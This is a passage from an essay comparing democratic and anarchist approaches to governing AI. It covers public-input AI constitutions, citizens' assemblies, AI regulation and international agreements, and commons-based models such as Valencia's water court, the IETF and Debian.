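| Assembly chosen by lot | Whoever convenes it, and partly its members | Only if a government acts on it | The government or parliament | No more than before |
| Regulation and audit | Legislators and regulators | Yes | A later legislature, or a court | Only where the law gives them that right |
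| Public ownership | The government or a public board | Yes, because the public is the owner | A later government | They can avoid the product but still pay for it |
| International agreement | Governments | Only through national law | Usually each state, by withdrawing | A state can stay out, but its citizens can't |

### Asking the public

Anthropic's early constitutions for Claude were lists of short principles. During training, a model compared possible answers, picked the one that better fitted a principle, and learned to answer that way. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried getting the principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave. Participants could add statements after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127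 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

To choose among these, the researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.57. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the agreement of at least 72 percent of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is still a kind of majority rule, because although the larger group could not outvote the smaller one, the two together could outvote a view that only 5 percent of people held.

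About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they did not specify how the models should resolve conflicts between principles.

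The researchers also made most of the decisions that shaped the result. They wrote the 21 statements that started the discussion, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and set the cut-off so that the public's constitution had the same number of ideas as Anthropic's. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give it the means to do so. Participants had a say in how a chatbot should talk, but not in whether Anthropic should build a stronger one or whom it should sell it to. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026 itself.

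OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for designing a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI supplied the list of policy questions and limited the grants to how models behave. The program drew nearly 1,000 applicants. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the ten teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team wrote guidelines that each had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But every session also included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority votes overruled them.

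OpenAI then ran its own survey, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected. A model that applied the company's rulebook, the Model Spec, ranked the same answers and agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. The participants weren't asked to read the rulebook, so this doesn't show that 80 percent of the public approves of it. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, deferred others and set the rest aside, without asking the participants about the final proposals. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-ranking rules, so the public has least influence over the rules that override all the others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but a survey seems unlikely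 to do that when the company is free to ignore the results.

Several companies can also consult the public together. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. It used deliberative polling, in which participants read balanced briefing papers, question experts and talk in small groups before giving their views. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft, and the topics were ones the industry was already considering, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Participants wanted agents mainly for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards such as requiring the user to approve each action before it became final. In the lab's *People Shaping AI*, a Cohere executive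 says the findings underline the importance of her company's existing priorities and a Meta executive praises collaboration, but neither names a product that will change.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly involves fewer people but gives them more time and lets them write their own proposals. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues, most fully in *Open Democracy* (2020), that groups of ordinary citizens chosen by lot should make laws as well as give advice. She thinks elections favour confident, well-connected people, whose similar experience leaves them with similar blind spots. A lottery gives everybody the same chance to serve and produces a more varied group, which should notice more problems. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) applies the idea to AI.

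One of her arguments for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If 41 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if each person's chance is 45 percent, the majority will be right only about a quarter of the time. The members of an assembly also stop being independent if they all learn about the issue from the same misleading lecture, so whoever chooses the speakers has a good deal of power over the assembly.

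For example, the organisers of a Swiss assembly in November 2025 wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in the country's French-speaking region, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery. Volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree (49 percent against 44), but the weighting more than corrected for this. A group of 40 can still leave out a minority by chance. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the population, a simple draw of that size has a 13 percent chance of including none of its members.

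EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the assembly's 20 proposals, which include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The members also asked that everyone remain free not to use AI. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly, and one of its professors gave the opening lecture. The members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, which may well be fair, but an outsider can't tell how much EPFL influenced them.

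Other assemblies have covered narrower subjects. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends on how the county government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*). An Irish jury of 24 people called for strong laws on AI in health care (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025)). For an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, Stanford recruited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life, with AI among the topics, which the Commission said would "inform"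 its work (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*).

None of these groups could make binding decisions, but in Ireland an assembly's advice has led to one. After an earlier citizens' assembly recommended lifting the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and 66 percent of voters voted to lift it in 2018. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a similar assembly on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In France, however, President Emmanuel Macron dropped or weakened many of the climate assembly's proposals after promising to pass them on "without filter".

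The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they never chose and can't remove. Members may also stop thinking like the public they are supposed to represent once they have learned about a subject. The Swiss members, for example, viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. A referendum answers much of Lafont's objection by giving the public the final decision, but voters then decide without the four days of learning that made the assembly valuable.

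An assembly also works too slowly to manage a crisis. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. This would suit a power like the surveillance system Bostrom describes, which would be switched off most of the time, provided that somebody can still punish the officials once the emergency is over.

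### Lazar and Himmelreich on who must answer to the public

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. First, he argues that AI doesn't in general raise the question of legitimacy that democracy exists to answer. Second, parliaments and agencies already govern much of what AI does, so extra participation would partly duplicate their work. Third, participation takes time and money, which leads to unfairness because some people have far more of both. Fourth, focusing on AI in isolation may miss more important things. Fifth, he doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

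The time these assemblies take is easy to underestimate. Members of the Snohomish assembly spent more than 1,000 hours on it in total, or at least 25 hours each. If a developer put a hundred important decisions a year to similar assemblies, the public would spend more than 100,000 hours a year on one company. Assemblies are also limited by the narrow questions they are given. If a hospital asks a panel to choose between two diagnostic systems, the panel can't easily answer that the hospital should hire more nurses instead.

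In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people increasingly deal with one another through algorithms, which determine who sees a post, who gets a job interview and who meets whom. Whoever designs the algorithm governs these relationships, even if everybody signed up voluntarily. Lazar thinks such power has to be justified in what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Suppose a social network deletes only death threats and gives every user a fair appeal. It does the right thing in the right way, but it may still have no authority to govern what millions of people can say to one another.

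By this standard, Anthropic's public constitution may have improved what the model did and even how the company chose its principles, but Anthropic still held the power. Lazar also argues, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people they make decisions about. A rejected borrower may learn why she didn't get a loan, but only the public can judge whether the bank should have this power over borrowers.

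Himmelreich's argument is more convincing for a company that sells photo-sorting software, while Lazar's is more convincing for one whose systems could replace an army. Their practical conclusions are closer than they seem. Himmelreich wants to bring AI under democratic control through more democratic agencies and executives rather than wider participation, and Lazar's demand for proper authority is hard to meet without public institutions of some kind. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the Indian Express in 2026, support such institutions because citizens can vote out a government and challenge its laws but can hardly see into an AI company. They argue that citizens shouldn't have to wait for an employee to resign in protest to learn that something is wrong.

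### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, though only by a two-thirds majority.

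Tran argues in *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025) that company lobbying, objections from member states and American trade pressure turned the Act into a diluted compromise. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that Europe leads the world in regulating digital technology but depends on foreign companies for the technology itself. A regulator's threat to withdraw a model from the market is less credible if European hospitals and offices can't work without it.

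California passed a milder law in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required independent audits of developers and held them liable for harm. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, protects employee whistleblowers, and provides for a public computing cluster. Tran describes it as a pragmatic compromise that Anthropic supported and other large companies opposed. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, compared with 3 percent under the European Act. Illinois and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not.

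At the federal level, most limits on AI companies are voluntary promises. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and said his company would give independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Within hours, Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. According to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also called on Washington to back an international slowdown. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

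Embedded evaluators could learn much more than inspectors who visit once a year. But Landemore and Tang object that companies bring in the evaluators and define the risk thresholds that the evaluators apply. An evaluator who finds a company breaking its own rules can report it but cannot stop a training run. The company could also lower its standards or withdraw its invitation. A law could fix this by having a public body choose the evaluators and by forbidding companies to dismiss them.

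*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls for the Senate to hold public hearings on AI under its next leader. Hickok and Rotenberg want this because in 2023 the then majority leader, Chuck Schumer, ran nine closed forums where technology executives briefed senators and the press could not listen. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls from November's midterm elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

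Local voters favoured restrictions on building data centres in 46 of 47 ballot measures. These votes came closer than any consultation to letting the people affected refuse a project. A town can keep out a data centre's noise and electricity demand, but it can't stop the company from building elsewhere and selling a model trained there to the town's employers.

The most far-reaching proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to the news site Common Dreams, it would prohibit the development and use of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The agency would answer to the president, so democratic oversight would depend largely on whether Congress and the courts could overrule it.

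Britain has relied on persuasion. In September King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December they published ten principles, including human control and fair sharing of the benefits. The principles came out of confidential discussions and are not meant to set out a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them (Khaleej Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The public had no vote on the principles, and they are not binding. The host was an unelected monarch and his guests were companies that the public might want to control, which is an odd way to pursue democratic oversight, though the attention may help Parliament to act.

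### Owning the machines

Public institutions that own AI systems can decide what to build, a power that regulators lack. The Swiss assembly asked for long-term funding for Apertus, a language model that EPFL and other public institutions released in 2025 with its parameters, training data and methods open to inspection. The California law's public computing cluster is meant for researchers who have no access to a company's data centre. Projects like these offer an alternative to commercial models, but they don't give the public control over other developers' models, and Apertus is far weaker than the leading systems.

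Some socialists want the public to own the leading developers as well. This could mean a share of the profits, a share of the votes or both. The two can differ widely. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns roughly an eighth of Meta's shares but casts most of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. If the public held half of an AI company without voting rights, it might become rich without being able to block any of the company's decisions.

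Full public ownership would let voters replace the people in charge by electing a different government, a power that shareholders in Meta lack. It would also give control of the strongest AI to the government, which already controls the police, the army and the tax office. A head of state who wanted to replace officials with machines loyal to him would no longer need to persuade a company to supply them. An independent public board would reduce this danger if different bodies appointed its members and could remove them. But an elected government could then no longer change AI policy quickly, and a government that controlled parliament could abolish the board.

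### Agreement between states

One country's rules can't protect its citizens from a system built abroad. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation larger than the EU, has drawn up the first international treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Hickok and Rotenberg expect it to come into force in 2027 with the support of nearly 50 nations. But the treaty does not cover national defence, gives states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, and allows them to withdraw.

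The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Such an agreement would have to overcome each government's fear that the others will keep racing. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others.

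Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each participant, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. Slowing down then makes sense if the chance that everyone else will do so is above 60 percent. One rival who is 90 percent reliable meets that threshold. With five such rivals, the chance that all of them keep their word is only 59 percent, so racing makes more sense. If inspections raised each rival's reliability to 95 percent, that chance would rise to 77 percent and slowing down would make sense again.

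Landemore and Tang conclude that the participants need verification and a witness they all trust, rather than a world government. They propose that the witness be an assembly of citizens from around the world, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members would still depend on technical inspectors to tell them what was happening in a data centre. A larger difficulty is that the stag hunt model applies only if every participant would rather slow down together than race alone. A government that thought a lead in AI could bring it permanent control of the world might value racing alone above the payoff of 10 for cooperating. Proof that everyone else had slowed down would then make it more eager to race.

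Campaigners had already suggested global assemblies (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). The Citizens' Track on AI coalition is trying to make citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* calls a long in-person process in as many countries as possible preferable but acknowledges that there may not be time for one. A rushed process would tend to give organisers more power, because they would choose the questions and speakers before assembly members had learned enough to object.

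### What anarchists object to

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control. She put consultation in the middle, under "tokenism", because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. She illustrated her article with a French student poster that conjugated "to participate" from "I participate" through "you participate", but ended with "they profit". Anarchists would say the same about the surveys that AI companies run, since the company still gives the orders even if participants may soften them. A survey can also strengthen the company by letting it tell critics that it has listened.

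Advocates of democratic oversight can accept most of this, since they too want more than surveys. They disagree with anarchists about regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the industry. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal. He also expected it to adopt more of the railroads' point of view as it aged.

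Regulators often drift this way because each company they regulate has far more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a safety rule costs each of five AI companies $1 billion a year and saves each of 200 million people $50. The benefit is twice the cost, but each company has reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $50. An AI regulator may also have to hire from the companies, use their models and rely on their account of how those models work. Fortunato adds that large technology companies and populist politicians both dislike courts and agencies that slow them down, so an independent regulator faces opposition from both groups.

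Anarchists also expect the state to want for itself the power it takes from companies. The 2026 dispute over limits on military use of AI gives them some support, because the government punished a developer for keeping restrictions. Supporters of democratic oversight can answer that the courts split over the case and that voters can still change the law. Anarchists will reply that no one should command the machines, even someone voters have chosen.

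### What democrats reply

The best argument for binding limits on AI is that a right to opt out protects people only from things that need their cooperation. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative, despite pressure from its manufacturer. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. The babies could not have refused it, and their mothers didn't know it was dangerous. Similarly, somebody who never uses AI could die in an epidemic that a stranger started with its help.

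An anarchist can agree that people may use force to stop the stranger, as Huemer allows in an emergency, without agreeing that anyone has authority. But preventing such an attack requires inspectors who decide what counts as dangerous before there is an emergency, and some developers will disagree with them. If nobody may bind a developer who disagrees, that developer decides for everybody who bears the risk. Christiano's argument for equal votes is strong here, because people can't each have their own level of exposure to an epidemic.

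The thalidomide case doesn't prove that regulators can go without outside oversight. In the 1980s the FDA took years to test drugs while people with AIDS were dying, and in 1988 activists blockaded its headquarters to demand faster access. They were sick, understood the risks, and wanted to refuse the agency's protection. The agency changed its procedures. Kelsey was right to overrule a company on behalf of people who could not consent, but the activists had a good case that nobody should overrule patients who understand a risk and choose to take it.

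Drawing the members of an oversight assembly by lot can also make capture harder, because a company that could court the same regulator for twenty years doesn't know in advance who the members will be. It can try to influence the organisers and experts instead, so rival groups should each choose some of the speakers, and the hearings should be public. This is more promising than hoping for unusually virtuous officials, although someone still has to carry out the assembly's decisions.

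### Measures both sides could accept

The easiest measures to agree on are those that take power away from a few people without giving it to a few others, such as a right to refuse AI. European law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Lawmakers could extend this to a right to reach a human being at a bank, clinic or public office and to live without an AI assistant, as the Swiss assembly wanted. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* that powerful organisations mostly use AI on people who can't opt out or seek a remedy. The right would mean little if the human service were much slower than the machine, so the law would have to set a standard for both.

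Both sides could also support openness about how developers test their systems, whom they sell to and what has gone wrong, along with protection for employees who reveal this information. On Lazar's view, the public needs it to judge whether power is legitimate, while La Boétie's followers would use it to decide when to stop cooperating. Developers need not release the parameters of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

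Breaking up concentrated control is harder to agree on. Tran reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and that large cloud companies also own chips and stakes in model developers. She wants cloud companies separated from chip companies and model developers, as Congress once forced railroads to give up their coal businesses. Social anarchists could welcome this as a step towards something better, while market anarchists would object to the force involved. Green anarchists might be indifferent, since there would be just as many data centres. Supporters of democratic oversight would need to check that having more competing developers didn't make the AI race more dangerous.

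Governments could also give the people affected by a system the power to stop it, but not to direct its use. A jury of residents, newly drawn for each case, could suspend a city's use of facial recognition or a county's automated benefit decisions, and officials would have to justify the system again before restarting it. This is close to the councils that McQuillan proposes, and it would grant far less power than creating a new agency with thousands of staff. A jury could still do harm by stopping something useful, such as a system that finds cancers earlier, so suspensions should be short unless a wider vote confirms them.

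Binding limits on the most dangerous models are the hardest proposal to reconcile with the anarchist critique. Most anarchists would refuse to call any enforcer legitimate, but those who accept force against an immediate danger might tolerate one with a narrow task. Its inspectors could halt a training run but not use the model themselves, their mandate would end after two years unless the public renewed it, and a jury chosen by lot could dismiss them. The limits on models would also apply to the government's own laboratories. Many democrats would want these conditions too, but governments that regard AI as a military advantage will be very reluctant to accept limits on their own laboratories.

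## Governing technology without a central authority

Anarchists who reject a state inspectorate, even one that a jury can dismiss, have to explain who would decide instead when a town's AI system harms somebody or two towns want the same electricity. Bookchin gave one of the most detailed answers. His programme combined his hopes for small factories with an equally important plan for political institutions.

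### Assemblies and delegates

*The Meaning of Confederalism* (Bookchin, 1989) proposes that the residents of each village, town or city neighbourhood meet face to face to make policy. Each assembly would send delegates to a council for the wider area, which would coordinate the assemblies and carry out their decisions. The assembly would give its delegates strict instructions and could recall them. Councils for larger areas would work the same way, but the more territory a council covered, the less power it would have. The assemblies would also control local farms and factories.

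Suppose twelve towns share a data centre. Their assemblies would decide whether to have one, what people may use it for and how much water it may take, and a council of their delegates would hire the engineers. If a heatwave then forces the centre to cut its load by a third, the council may have to choose between the hospital's booking system and the schools' tutoring system without instructions. The delegates can go back and ask their assemblies, which might take two weeks, or they can decide on the spot and so make policy. Bookchin doesn't want delegates to make policy because he thinks they would quickly become bureaucrats. The assemblies could rank the uses in advance, but they can't foresee every emergency.

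Bookchin doesn't think small communities are automatically free. Feudal Europe was decentralised and rigidly hierarchical, and self-sufficient villages in India and China supported despots. Biehl writes in *The Politics of Social Ecology* that even the most democratic medieval communes of Flanders, Italy and the Rhône valley excluded the poor, the unskilled, field workers and most immigrants. They later fell under oligarchic councils or families such as the Medici. Bookchin's remedy is to combine local assemblies with confederation and an education in citizenship. His plan is hard to test, because he can blame any failure on the lack of one of these three elements.

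From 2012, during a war, Kurdish revolutionaries in northern Syria set up neighbourhood councils partly on Bookchin's model. Observers disagree about how much the councils decided and how much the dominant party did. Debbie Bookchin and van Outryve's *The Confederation as the Commune of Communes* describes a peaceful attempt, a congress of local groups that wanted to form a confederation. All members could help write the rules of debate online beforehand, but once the delegates met, they quickly grew uncomfortable with so much procedure.

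### Small models under local control

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argues for "frugal AI" in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). Organisations rooted in a community would collect their own data and build small models for particular tasks. They would pool their resources and tools to challenge the largest companies.

DAIR is helping to build such a network, which its *Huniki Federation* describes as a group of language-technology start-ups that share data and resources but remain independent. Customers would reach all of their products through one interface, running on a small data centre built for the purpose. One member, Lesan, translates Amharic and Tigrinya, languages that large companies have had little commercial reason to serve well. A small team with good data and native speakers could plausibly do better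 than a company that gives these languages little attention. But the members are businesses, and having a local supplier doesn't in itself give speakers of these languages a vote in how the technology is run.

The Cosmos Institute doubts that communities can run AI by voluntary agreement. Running AI requires paying for chips, setting technical standards and settling disputes over data, and the institute thinks communities lack the money, skill and legal authority to do this. It also asks who belongs to the community. Membership is harder to define for the speakers of a language, who may live on four continents, than for Bookchin's town, where it could include everyone who lives there. The people who attend design meetings are often activists and academics, who may not want what other users want.

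Six organisations can probably settle most of this by talking, since they form only 15 pairs. Six hundred would form 179,700 pairs and would need a standing body to make rules for everyone. They would then have to choose who sits on that body and stop those people from taking over, as in any other confederation.

### The water court of Valencia

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals without state managers or private owners. Many economists expected such arrangements to fail because each user gains by taking too much. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described some that had lasted for centuries, and drew eight design principles from them.

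The irrigated farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, illustrates all eight. Each canal serves a known area, and the right to water belongs to the land, so everyone knows who may use it. The rules suit local conditions. In a drought, for instance, the crops that need water most get priority. The farmers have a say in their rules and elect the official who runs their canal. Monitoring takes little effort, because a farmer waiting for his turn has good reason to watch the neighbour who is using the water. Fines start low and rise for serious or repeated offences.

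Disputes go to a court made up of the canals' elected heads. According to the Cosmos Institute, the court has met every Thursday morning outside a door of Valencia Cathedral for at least five centuries. Hearings are oral, and the court usually decides on the spot. The last two principles concern relations with larger bodies. Governments have recognised the farmers' right to organise, and the canals form a lower tier under the shared court.

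In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies of shared resources and found that the evidence mostly supported the principles. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) wants to apply Ostrom's findings to AI by letting the people affected help make, monitor and revise its rules. The comparison fits chips and electricity, which can run short as water can, better than it fits models, which can be copied without leaving less for anyone else. Monitoring can also be harder with AI, because a borrower can't see how a bank's model treated the previous applicant, whereas a farmer can see whether his neighbour's irrigation gate is open.

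Ostrom's work is a model for polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies govern and none has the final say over everything. This differs from anarchism because its supporters want each body to have limits and rivals but can accept that these bodies have authority. The water court, for example, can fine a farmer who inherited his land and never agreed to its rules, and Spanish law makes its rulings binding. The farmer also answers to a town council, the Spanish state and the European Union. Social anarchists can admire how the farmers manage their own canals, but by Simmons's standard of consent, even an old and well-run court has no right to obedience from people who never accepted it.

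### Doctors, insurers and buyers

For AI, the Cosmos Institute would rely on institutions that already exist. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe, and hospitals could refuse to buy systems that didn't meet professional standards. An insurer could charge a clinic more if its doctors ignored those standards. If using an unapproved diagnostic tool raised the clinic's premium from $60,000 to $100,000 a year, the clinic would have a strong reason to drop the tool even if no law forbade it. An AI company would therefore have to satisfy many bodies it doesn't control, which is harder than winning over one regulator.

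These checks work best when the harm falls on somebody who can sue. An insurer cares about a misdiagnosis because it may have to pay the claim, but it has less reason to care about a harm so large that it could never pay. Private insurers would not fully cover American nuclear power stations, so in 1957 Congress limited the operators' liability and promised public money for a major accident.

Professional bodies also have their own interests. A reader of the Cosmos essay pointed out that taxi drivers could declare self-driving cars unsafe when their real objection was that the cars would take their jobs. Large buyers can also push in the wrong direction, as when the US Defense Department demanded fewer restrictions on Claude.

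The institute admits that adding more of these bodies would not change who builds the strongest models. A handful of developers would still control them, and decisions about model security or dangerous capabilities would still need governments. A hospital can refuse to buy a model, but it can't stop the developer from training a stronger one or giving it to an army. These checks therefore protect patients and borrowers much better than they protect against a coup.

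### Michels and Freeman

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels would have expected Bookchin's delegates to become rulers anyway. In *Political Parties* (1911), written before he became a supporter of Mussolini, he studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. Their commitment to democracy should have made them the least likely to develop an elite, but he found one there too. A party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time officials. They learn how to run meetings, and they control the funds, the newspapers and the flow of information, while most members are too busy to attend. Officials who came from a factory also dread going back to it, so they fight to keep their posts. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

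Michels's law has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union where two parties had competed for decades and regularly replaced each other in office. Printers earned good wages, so an official who lost an election could return to his trade without losing much. The pressures Michels described are still common, even where nobody draws a salary. In 2014 Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied 683 wikis, which are websites written by their users, and found that they tended to become more oligarchic as they grew.

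Anarchists who decide to do without officials may face a problem that Jo Freeman, an American feminist, saw in the women's movement and described in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970. Groups with no formal leaders had informal ones, usually a circle of friends who talked between meetings and settled matters before everyone else arrived. Newcomers couldn't challenge these women, because the women officially held no power. Journalists who needed someone to quote picked their own spokeswomen, whom the movement had never chosen and couldn't dismiss.

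Freeman wanted groups to assign specific tasks to specific people, rotate those tasks, share information widely and hold everyone with a task responsible to the group. She did not recommend a conventional hierarchy. Delegates who found the confederation's rules of debate too procedural were rejecting part of her remedy.

### Votes for sale

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner can alter it. Enthusiasts have used blockchains to create organisations without managers, known as decentralised autonomous organisations. Members hold tokens, vote on proposals in proportion to the number they hold, and often let software carry out the result. Since the votes are public, researchers can measure who has power.

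The analysis firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in several of the largest organisations, fewer than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. Robin Fritsch and colleagues examined three prominent organisations the same year and also found that a small number of accounts held most of the votes. But these large holders rarely overturned what the great majority of smaller voters wanted, so the concentration had done less visible damage than might be expected. A republican political theorist would still call the small holders dominated, because the large holders had the power to overrule them.

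People who can buy votes can also borrow them. In April 2022 somebody borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds and used it to acquire a large majority of the votes in a project called Beanstalk. The attacker used these votes to approve a proposal to hand over the project's funds, then repaid the loan and kept roughly $80 million, and the software followed its rules throughout. Buterin, who has done as much as anyone to make such organisations possible, had already criticised voting by token holdings.

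### Two organisations that lasted

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has written many of the internet's technical standards since 1986. Anyone can take part, and it has no formal members whose votes could be counted. Its groups work by "rough consensus". A chair decides whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, sometimes after asking people to hum for or against. IETF guidance says that a proposal with five supporters and a hundred opponents could in principle have rough consensus, if the group had answered all of the opponents' technical objections.

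The IETF makes a permanent elite less likely by having ten volunteers, drawn by lot, select most of its senior leaders. This arrangement grew out of a revolt in 1992, when participants objected to the senior board's plan to change how the internet addresses computers. Large companies still pay for many participants' time, so the system isn't equally open to everyone in practice.

Nobody has to adopt an IETF standard, so people can reject bad ones, but good ones also spread more slowly. The IETF agreed on a new addressing system in the 1990s because the old one would run out of addresses, and three decades later only around half of Google's users connect with it. Open standards also failed to stop power from concentrating in the services that companies built with them. Komaitis thinks the original protocols still give people a way to avoid those platforms, because they can publish and build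 alternatives without a platform's permission.

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers have produced since 1993, has more formal rules. Roughly a thousand developers elect a leader every year by ranking the candidates, and they can overrule the leader by vote. Under the constitution, nobody has to do any work for the project. In 2014 the developers argued bitterly over which program should start the system and manage its services. Some of those who lost copied the whole of Debian, replaced the program and continued under the name Devuan. The outvoted citizen in Wolff's argument doesn't have this option, because she can't copy a country.

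Debian and the IETF lasted partly because nobody can buy votes in Debian or a place in the IETF's draw, as an investor can buy tokens in a blockchain organisation. Their officials also control neither a large treasury nor most participants' wages, so they have little to protect. People who disagree can ignore the result or leave with a working copy, so leaders have to keep persuading them. Size doesn't explain why the two lasted, since Freeman's groups were tiny and the IETF works worldwide. Written rules aren't enough either, because the German Social Democrats and the blockchain organisations had plenty of them.

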